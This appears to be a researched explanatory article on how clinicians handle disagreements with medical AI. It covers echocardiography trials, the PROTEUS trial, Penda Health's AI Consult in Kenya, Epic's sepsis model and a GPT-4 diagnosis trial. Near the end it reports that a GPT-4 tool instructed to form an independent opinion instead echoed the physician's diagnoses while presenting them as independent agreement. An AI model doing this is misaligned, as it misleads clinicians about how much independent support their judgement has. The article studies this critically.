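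The trial only had to show that the AI was not much worse than sonographers. The AI did better, with a rate of substantial changes 10.4 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 13.2). It also saved the sonographers about two minutes per scan.

### What blinding removes

The cardiologists didn't know whether the AI or a person had made the first tracing. When asked to guess after each scan, they were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure the rest of the time. The researchers had the AI trace only one heartbeat, although it could have traced them all, so that its tracings would look like the human ones.

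Because the cardiologists were blinded, their opinions about AI couldn't systematically affect how often they made corrections. Otherwise, those who distrust software might have corrected it more often, and those who worry about being sued might have left its result alone. The difference in corrections must therefore come from the tracings themselves. But the trial can't show how often cardiologists would override an AI in ordinary practice, where they would know they were checking one. Researchers could test this by showing cardiologists the same tracings with different labels.

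Most of the AI's advantage came from scans where the cardiologist couldn't guess the source. On these, cardiologists changed the AI's result by 1.9 points on average and the sonographer's by 3.6. When they guessed that the AI had done the tracing, they changed the result by almost the same amount whether the AI had done it (3.6 points) or a sonographer had (3.8). They guessed after finishing, so an odd-looking tracing may have prompted both the correction and the guess.

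### Why fewer corrections need not mean fewer errors

Cardiologists correct only the errors they notice. Suppose that sonographers make substantial errors in 30 of 100 scans and cardiologists correct 27 of them. The AI makes such errors in only 25 of 100 scans, but its tracings look more convincing, so cardiologists correct only 17. These correction rates, 27% and 17%, are about the same as in the trial, but three errors remain in the reports that started from a sonographer's tracing and eight in those that started from the AI's.

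The trial shows that a first measurement strongly influences the final one. In the AI group, the final result differed from the first by more than 5 points in 17% of scans, but differed from a cardiologist's earlier result by that much in 50%. He and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Anchoring affected the sonographer group too, so it isn't specific to AI.

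The best evidence that the AI improved accuracy is that final results were closer to the earlier cardiologist's when the AI had measured first. That cardiologist had read the scan in 2019 for the patient's ordinary care, without this AI's tracing. However, cardiologists' readings vary a lot, so the earlier result is not a true reference standard. Software that avoided extreme values could also come closer to that result on average without being better at identifying unusual hearts. Comparing a sample of the final results with cardiac MRI would be a stronger test.

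When image quality was poor, cardiologists changed the AI's results by almost as much as they changed the sonographers' (4.2 and 4.3 points on average), so the AI had no clear advantage on the images that are hardest to measure.

Randomised trials of AI for heart ultrasound are still few, according to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, lists two trials about the later decision of whether to use coronary angiography, an invasive test in which doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries to look for narrowing. The trials are CarDIA-AI, for which the checklist cites the design paper, and PROTEUS.

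### PROTEUS: does the AI improve referrals?

PROTEUS tested EchoGo Pro, which analyses stress echocardiograms. These are ultrasound images of the heart taken at rest and under stress, from exercise or a drug. If part of the heart wall moves poorly under stress, a narrowed artery may be reducing its blood supply. The software uses only the images to classify the patient's risk of severe coronary artery disease as high or low.

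*PROTEUS Study* (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a trial in which patients at up to 20 British hospitals would have their scan interpreted either as usual or by clinicians who also received the AI's report. The clinicians decided whom to refer for angiography and knew which patients were in the AI group. Blinding them would have been difficult because the trial compared having a report with not having one.

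A referral counted as correct if angiography found disease that needed a stent or surgery. A decision not to refer counted as wrong if the patient had an acute coronary event within six months. The trial randomised 2,341 patients. Clinical Trials Arena's *Ultromics's EchoGo misses primary endpoint in heart disease trial* gives the referrals for each group. The missed cases below are calculated from the trial's sensitivity figures.

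| | Usual care | With EchoGo Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patients referred for angiography | 36 | 49 |
| Correct referrals | 27 | 34 |
| Missed cases | 22 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 55.1% | 64.2% |

The AUC was 0.63 with the AI and 0.55 without it, where guessing would give 0.5. To succeed, PROTEUS had to rule out the AI lowering the AUC by more than 0.05. The estimated difference was 0.09 in the AI's favour, but the trial missed its endpoint because the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.39, a range that includes both a large benefit and considerable harm.

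Ross Upton, who presented the results and co-founded Ultromics, which makes EchoGo Pro, pointed to the small number of referrals. According to Medicom's conference report, he said clinicians had referred 8% of patients, while the plan relied on an earlier study in which they referred 15%. The rate looks even lower in the trial's own figures, since 85 of 2,341 is less than 4%.

The plan was also optimistic about accuracy. Woodward and colleagues, many of whom work for Ultromics, assumed an AUC of 0.95 in both groups. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography*, clinicians using the AI in an earlier reader study reached 0.93, and their sensitivity rose by 10%. Recognising disease in a stored scan is a narrower task than deciding whom to refer, and the reader study's results evidently didn't carry over to referral decisions.

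Hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms seemed to gain more, which would make sense because their readers have less practice. Their AUC was 0.33 without the AI and 0.58 with it, but the confidence interval for the difference (−0.02 to 0.62) includes zero. An AUC of 0.33 is also worse than guessing, which suggests that the subgroup had too few cases for a reliable estimate.

### How often clinicians and EchoGo Pro agreed

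Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, compared the clinician's interpretation with the AI's report for 854 patients in the trial's AI group:

| Clinician's interpretation | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 | 153 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 | 691 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
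| Total | 74 | 558 | 222 | 854 |

They report 60% agreement (512 of 854), but this counts every rejected scan as a failure to agree. Among the 625 patients for whom both gave a definite answer, agreement was 82%. Most patients had negative results, though, so the AI would still have agreed with the clinicians 74% of the time if it had assigned the same number of high and low ratings at random. Of the 115 patients with a positive interpretation, the AI rated only 38 as high risk.

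The table has only one interpretation per patient, so it can't show whether clinicians changed their minds. The plan for PROTEUS was to measure how often the report changed a management decision, which would reveal more about oversight. The table also lacks a reference standard. Mahdavi and colleagues calculate that counting a patient as positive if either the clinician or the AI called them positive would raise the number of positives from 153 to 189. That would help only if enough of the extra 36 patients had the disease.

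Disagreement was more common in some patients:

| Patients | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|
| All with two definite answers | 18% |
| No cardiovascular risk factor | 9% |
| High blood pressure | 22% |
| Diabetes | 26% |
| Known coronary artery disease | 28% |

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that clinicians take a patient's history into account, whereas EchoGo Pro has only the images. A simpler possible explanation is that clinicians make more positive diagnoses in patients with diabetes or known heart disease. The AI disagreed with 67% of positive interpretations but only 7% of negative ones, so these patients would have more disagreements even if the AI handled all scans the same way. The comparisons also examine each condition separately, although the conditions often occur together.

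EchoGo Pro rejected 222 scans (26%). The stated reason was poor image quality, but according to the paper's methods section, the count also includes late reports. Clinicians interpreted 219 of the rejected scans, and found only 10 scans inconclusive overall. The patients whose scans were rejected got no second opinion from the AI, including 38 with a positive interpretation. EchoGo Pro rejected men's scans somewhat more often than women's.

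### What cardiologists say they would do

Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about disagreements with AI tools in general. Their most common answer was that they would order more investigations. Many would ask a colleague or review the patient's records, and a few would do nothing further.

The survey also asked cardiologists how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary disease and the AI contradicted them, and 65% if the AI had found disease that they hadn't. In the first situation, cardiologists with more confidence in AI said they would need to be more confident in their own diagnosis. Bayes' rule would predict this, since disagreement from a source you trust is stronger evidence that you are wrong, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical.

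The cardiologists were saying what they would do, not reporting what they had done. It is easy to say in a survey that you would order another test, and few doctors would admit that they might give in to the software. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists dismissed more than half of the AI's alerts without consulting anyone.

British hospitals perform about 61,000 of these scans a year. If EchoGo Pro analysed all of them and the rate of disagreement stayed the same, there would be about 8,000 disagreements a year. If cardiologists did act as they say, most of these might lead to another test.

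### Should the doctor defer, overrule or ask a colleague?

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine the main answers from ethicists and guidelines. Their test case is a 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient without drugs.

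The best argument for deferring to the AI is that doctors will help more patients by following it if it is right in most disagreements. Pozzi and colleagues object that good average performance doesn't make the AI an authority on a particular patient, such as one who has told the doctor about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. Nobody has shown that EchoGo Pro is right in most disagreements. Deferring to it in PROTEUS would have meant treating 77 patients with a positive interpretation as low risk, and doctors would have had no AI result to follow when it rejected a scan.

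The argument for letting doctors *overrule* the AI is that a doctor who is responsible to the patient for a decision needs control over it. Many patients and cardiologists seem to agree. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients and 11 Dutch cardiologists, two of them still in training, about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses health records to rule out coronary disease. Ten of the cardiologists and 11 of the patients thought that the clinician should remain fully responsible. Five cardiologists and nine patients said that a professional should always check the result and be able to overrule it.

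These interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before the participants could have used ARGUS in ordinary care, so they too were describing what they expected. Two cardiologists and three patients would let doctors overrule the AI on intuition. This is a weakness in the argument because, as Drogt and colleagues warn, intuition can reflect bias about who gets heart disease. One woman said she had received about five different diagnoses and spent three separate weeks in hospital without an explanation.

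Pozzi and colleagues point out that guidelines protecting a doctor's power to overrule AI rarely specify when to use it. A doctor who overruled the AI in every disagreement would make the same decisions as she would without it.

Kempt and Nagel propose a second opinion from another doctor whenever the AI contradicts the first. Two doctors can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a lung clot may not have time to wait, and that the second doctor might suggest yet another treatment. The delay matters less at a stress echocardiography clinic, where patients are usually not emergency cases. It is harder to answer their other objection, that the rule treats agreement as safe even though the doctor and the AI can both be wrong. In PROTEUS, the rule would have sent 113 patients to another cardiologist,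 but none of the 474 in whom the cardiologist and the AI had both found nothing.

Pozzi and colleagues propose having no standard protocol and instead asking why the doctor's judgment differs from the AI's output. If the AI lacks information that the doctor has, she can take that into account. If the difference comes from how much weight each gives to the risk of bleeding, the patient's wishes should count. She can also compromise, for example by prescribing blood thinners for a shorter time. The cardiologists in He and colleagues' trial made a similar compromise whenever they changed a measurement by a few points rather than fully accepting or overriding it.

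This is a good way to think about treatment, where there may be no single right answer, but it works less well for diagnosis. Whether an artery is severely narrowed is a question of fact, and the cardiologist can't learn from a rating of "high risk" why the AI's result differs from hers. Without a default procedure, a busy doctor may also resolve the disagreement in whatever way is quickest, and her hospital would find it hard to tell whether she had considered the AI's result.

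A better rule for stress echocardiograms would require a second reading by default but let doctors skip it for a stated reason. This would also address a concern about strict rules from one of the interviewed cardiologists, who argued that a doctor could no longer be responsible for a treatment if a score dictated it. Under this rule, a colleague would only have to look at the scan, and the doctors would still make the decision.

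## Primary care in Nairobi: an AI that checks the clinician's decision

A second reading from a colleague is harder to get in clinics where clinicians see patients alone. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, relies mainly on *clinical officers*, who complete three years of academic training and a supervised one-year internship, then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks their decisions as they enter them in the patient record.

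AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that Penda wrote instructions for the model instead of retraining it. The instructions contained a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of when to raise an alert.

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians used it mostly for difficult cases and might skip it when a case seemed familiar, so it couldn't help a clinician who was confident but wrong. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically in the background.

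### One visit, four checks

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a cough and a runny nose. AI Consult runs each time the clinical officer fills in an important field and moves on.

1. She describes the illness but forgets the child's temperature and breathing rate. A red pop-up appears, which she must acknowledge before continuing. She takes the measurements.
2. Her notes don't mention whether the child is drinking normally. A yellow bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
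3. She enters a viral cold as the diagnosis and gets a green tick.
4. She prescribes an antibiotic, which doesn't work against viruses, and gets another red pop-up. She must acknowledge it but can keep the prescription. If she removes it, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green.

The clinical officer makes the final decision, and Korom and colleagues describe no arbitration if she overrides a red alert.

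Yellow alerts can matter too. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his raised heart rate, which she could have left unopened, prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

AI Consult bases its assessment on the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, whereas the AI in the German breast screening safety net scored images without using the radiologist's verdict. AI Consult's assessment may therefore repeat the clinician's mistake, and it can't take account of a symptom she didn't record.

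### The 2026 randomised trial

The best evidence on AI Consult comes from a trial in Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients, and reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had learned from the alerts would also treat her other patients differently.

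The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
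| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw rate was slightly higher with the AI. The 23% is a reduction in the odds after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

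Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics with many patients in the AI group, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. Still, an estimate that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit.

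The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

The expert panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. These results are encouraging, but AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same diagnosis look better justified. The more concrete measures, such as antibiotic decisions, showed no clear improvement, although some covered few patients.

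The control group may also have learned from the AI before the trial. Half of Penda's clinicians had AI Consult until 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began. Any control clinicians who had used it would have kept what they had learned, making the two groups more alike.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. It also judged whether the clinician's response was justified:

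| Clinician's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, and the panel thought they were right in 18 of them (8%). By the panel's standard, the clinicians would have done better by following nearly every red alert.

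That standard is only expert opinion, however, and the physicians could see the AI's advice, which may have influenced them. A clinician might also have had a good reason that she didn't write down, such as the patient being unable to afford a test. The review covered only red alerts, so it didn't measure how many errors received a green tick.

An earlier review suggested that clinicians were also too ready to accept bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the on-request version. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) some or all of that advice appeared in the final record. The researchers contrast this with the beneficial advice, 22% of which clinicians followed.

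The comparison probably exaggerates how much the AI misled clinicians. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, although the mistake was her own. But she usually had to change something to follow beneficial advice.

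### Penda's push to resolve red alerts

The trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the AI. Penda had tried a more active approach in the study by Korom and colleagues, which it conducted with OpenAI from 30 January to 18 April 2025. OpenAI paid for that study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical help for developing AI Consult.

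The 2025 study covered 15 clinics and, according to its abstract, 39,849 visits (its two groups add up to 39,579). Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI, leaving 57 with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 visits on a five-point scale without knowing about AI Consult. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

In the first month, clinicians had initial training but no active encouragement to use the tool. From March, Penda added coaching:

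| Reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the AI | First month | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets overlap, so the evidence that coaching had an effect is only suggestive. Penda also made the software faster and refined its alerts during the first month, which could explain some of the improvement.

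The reductions during coaching amount to one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14. These counts are uncertain because the raters agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. But the raters didn't know which clinicians had used the AI, so random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

As in the trial, patients did not clearly benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this question.

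Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues concluded that the AI's advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had no access to the AI. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did. The software generated red alerts in both cases, but it's unclear whether the infant's clinician saw them, because the pop-ups weren't yet reliably visible.

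### Why "left in red" fell

Penda measured clinicians' response to the AI by the share of visits *left in red*, meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was red. It also ran the software silently for clinicians without access, to count the alerts they would have received. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. By the end, the share was about 20% with the AI and 40% without.

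By a rough calculation, about half of the fall came from fewer initial alerts and the rest from changes clinicians made after an alert. The share of visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If clinicians had left the same proportion of these alerts unresolved as before, this drop alone would have reduced the share left in red from about 37% to 29%.

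Korom and colleagues believe clinicians had fewer initial alerts because they had learned to make better decisions. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Their notes became longer, which could reflect more thorough examinations or just more detailed records of the same examinations.

Changes after an alert are ambiguous too. The clinician may have accepted good advice, such as removing an unnecessary antibiotic, or she may have dropped a treatment she still believes is right just to clear the alert. The easiest way to improve the score can be to give worse treatment. For example, one clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

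Penda's coaching may have encouraged clinicians to comply with the AI. Managers told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how she ranked among her colleagues. By the end, clinicians at the 10th percentile left no visits in red. Their decisions may have been excellent, but they no longer kept any decision that the AI rated red.

The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it was green. The alerts were therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no significant error. For the choice of tests, red alerts didn't predict errors (29% for red and 31% for green). These raters couldn't see the AI's advice, which may be one reason they judged clinicians less harshly than the trial's panel did.

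Penda could reduce the pressure to comply by leaving a red alert out of the score if the clinician gave a good reason for keeping her decision.

### Would it work in other clinics?

Clinicians at Penda had a lot of support in using the AI tool. Before they used the first version, an orientation warned them that it could make errors. During the 2025 rollout, experienced users at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limitations and coached colleagues individually. Clinicians also learned to write notes during the visit, because an alert about a prescription comes too late if the patient is already collecting the medicine.

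Penda's teaching sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Such cases build trust in the AI, but they don't teach clinicians to recognise bad advice. Korom and colleagues do not describe any test of that skill.

A clinic without this support shouldn't expect the error reductions from the coaching period. In the first month, when Penda's clinicians had the software and basic training but no coaching, they left almost as many visits in red as colleagues without the AI. The trial is a better guide to what happens without extra incentives, but its clinicians still had Penda's regular audits and feedback, a shared electronic record, and on-site laboratories and pharmacies. A clinic with no laboratory can make little use of advice to order a blood test.

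The trial's researchers point out that AI Consult might help more in clinics with lower standards, because there would be more errors to prevent. But such clinics may also keep poorer notes, which would give AI Consult less to check. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so clinics can't rely on the regulator to settle who is qualified to use it.

A new clinic could start by running the software without showing clinicians the alerts, as Penda did for its control group. Local physicians could review the alerts to judge whether the advice suited the clinic's patients and supplies before clinicians had to decide whether to follow it. Paying the physicians would probably be the larger expense, since the model cost about four cents per patient in the trial.

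## Giving the model the clinician's judgement: sepsis alerts and written diagnoses

AI Consult receives the clinician's diagnosis because she types it into the record. Other software uses her judgement less visibly, through the orders in the patient's record. If she orders an antibiotic, the estimated risk of infection can rise, and she could mistake that rise for confirmation of her suspicion.

The best-documented example concerns *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records, released a sepsis model whose inputs included antibiotics. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds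 of American hospitals adopted it.

### Was the alert ahead of the doctor?

In a hypothetical case, a doctor notices at 2 pm that a patient is feverish and confused. She suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and starts an antibiotic. The treatment raises the risk score, which triggers an alert at 2:20. At 5 pm the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation would count the alert as correct and almost three hours early, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

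Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how accurate the Epic model was before clinicians acted. They analysed 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center. Their sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, that order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

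| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than guessing, so the model was no use for finding patients whom clinicians didn't yet suspect.

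Hidden clinician input explains only part of the fall in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By a rough calculation, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from having less data, collected earlier, and the other 0.06 from losing the clinicians' orders.

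The scoring method may also have lowered the result. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off. A patient who never had sepsis or a relevant order could collect scores for days, while one who developed sepsis might have only a few hours' worth. Patients without sepsis therefore had more chances of a high score, which could explain an AUC slightly below 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many evaluations of such models are done at the patient level, and the model's AUC in outside tests has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

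An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert that comes after the first order can still help if it gets a nurse to give the antibiotic sooner. The benefit then comes from speeding up a decision the doctor has already made, so the hospital shouldn't count the alert as a second opinion.

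### What the second version changed

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model is trained on each health system's own patients, and its inputs still include medication administration and procedures, so clinicians' actions can affect the score.

Clinicians' orders seem to matter much less to version 2 of the sepsis model than to version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct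 warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

This comparison with clinicians' orders is more informative than the usual one with the formal definition of sepsis. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read cases based on real patients and suggested starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. An alert five hours before that point could still come two hours after clinicians would have suggested treatment.

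The study's definition of sepsis also depended on clinicians' judgement. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the software flagged a patient with sepsis and the doctor dismissed the alert and never treated the infection, the study would record a false alarm. This definition therefore makes the clinician look right in the overrides that would do most harm. Doctors might also order cultures and antibiotics because of an alert, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the new version arrived, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

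Most alerts are still false. With a threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians are bound to override many alerts, and Wong and colleagues suggest a team huddle or a nurse's bedside check to separate real cases from false ones. Neither they nor Kamran and colleagues describe users' training. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the Michigan findings remain relevant to them.

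### How much can software predict from a hospital bill?

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined the same problem more generally in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They distinguish *clinician-initiated data*, which exist because a clinician decided something, from data that come directly from the patient's body. A doctor's decision to order an unusual test is the first kind, and its result is the second.

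A doctor's decision to order a test can be more informative than the result. In one study of white blood cell counts, patients with a normal count taken at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could predict patient outcomes from clinicians' decisions, using billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. The records showed which tests and drugs a hospital had charged for on the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, a long stay with 0.82 and readmission with 0.71. A published benchmark that used full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

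The two sets of results come from different hospitals, so they are only roughly comparable. The billing models also used age, type of insurance and how the patient was admitted, and simple models using only such information achieved much of the accuracy. A similar AUC also doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' decisions. But if a model is barely more accurate than one built on billing data, its developer has little evidence that it could give a doctor new information.

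A model that relies on orders can also mislead. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous disease and gets a normal result. She rules the disease out, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because of the order. If she responds by ordering more tests, those orders could raise the risk estimate further.

They propose using separate models, one that estimates risk from what the clinicians have done and another that estimates it from the scan alone. If the clinicians' actions suggested a low risk of a lung clot but the scan model estimated a high one, the hospital would know that someone should look again. Software that combines both sources into a single score would hide this disagreement.

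### Asking a language model before or after deciding

With a language model, doctors can state their reasoning outright. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians who had only conventional resources, although the model alone scored far higher than either group. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had little experience writing instructions for the model.

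Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a more structured procedure would help. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. They recruited 70 licensed American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and randomly assigned their sessions to one of two workflows:

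- *AI as first opinion.* The physician pastes the case into the software, reads its list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then writes her own answers.
- *AI as second opinion.* The physician answers with the help of conventional resources such as Google or PubMed. She then pastes in the case together with her answers, reads the AI's analysis, and keeps or revises what she wrote.

The software could then produce a table listing each diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and the evidence for and against it. The physician could discuss the table with the AI, but her final answer stood without arbitration. A facilitator demonstrated how to paste in a case and reminded participants that the output could contain errors, but did not test whether they could spot them.

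| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both workflows beat conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The 3-point gap between the workflows could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6.

The 75% is the average score for the first answers that physicians in the second-opinion group gave, before they used the AI. Their later 82% therefore includes any gain they would have made by reconsidering their answers without it, so a group that did only that would have been a fairer comparison. The 85% doesn't have this problem, because it comes from other physicians.

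The AI also made some answers worse. Everett and colleagues looked separately at the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would affect a patient. After the AI's second opinion, this score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were one point out of four, while 29 of the rises were two points or more. Physicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts than those who got it second (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

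Everett and colleagues credit the design of the software for the AI helping in their trial but not in the 2024 one, since the AI alone performed about equally well in both (a median of 92% in 2024 and 89.5% in theirs). But the physicians also differed, as 32% had never used generative AI in the earlier trial, compared with 8% in this one. The new procedure also ensured that the full case went into the model every time, which may have mattered more than the synthesis. A trial that randomised physicians between the ordinary and the customised chatbot could separate these explanations.

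### The AI's list changes when it includes the doctor's

In the second-opinion workflow, the software had instructions to analyse the case on its own before considering the physician's answers. The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the software didn't seem to do this, and Everett and colleagues checked after the trial.

They sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's supposedly independent list with the three diagnoses a physician had first written down. The AI's list contained all three in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had received only the case. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

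The sample is small and covers only two of the six cases, but the result is plausible. A language model produces each word from all the text it has received, and an instruction to ignore some of that text doesn't remove it. Here the model already had the clinician's diagnosis when it gave its own, unlike a colleague who forms an opinion before reading the clinician's.

This content steering undermines the synthesis. If the table credits pneumonia to both the physician and the AI, she will naturally become more confident in it. How confident she should become depends on how often the AI would have agreed with her if she had been wrong. In this invented example, she starts with a 60% chance of being right:

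| | AI agrees when she is right | AI agrees when she is wrong | Her chance of being right once it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI receives only the case | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| AI also receives her diagnosis | 95% | 76% | 65% |

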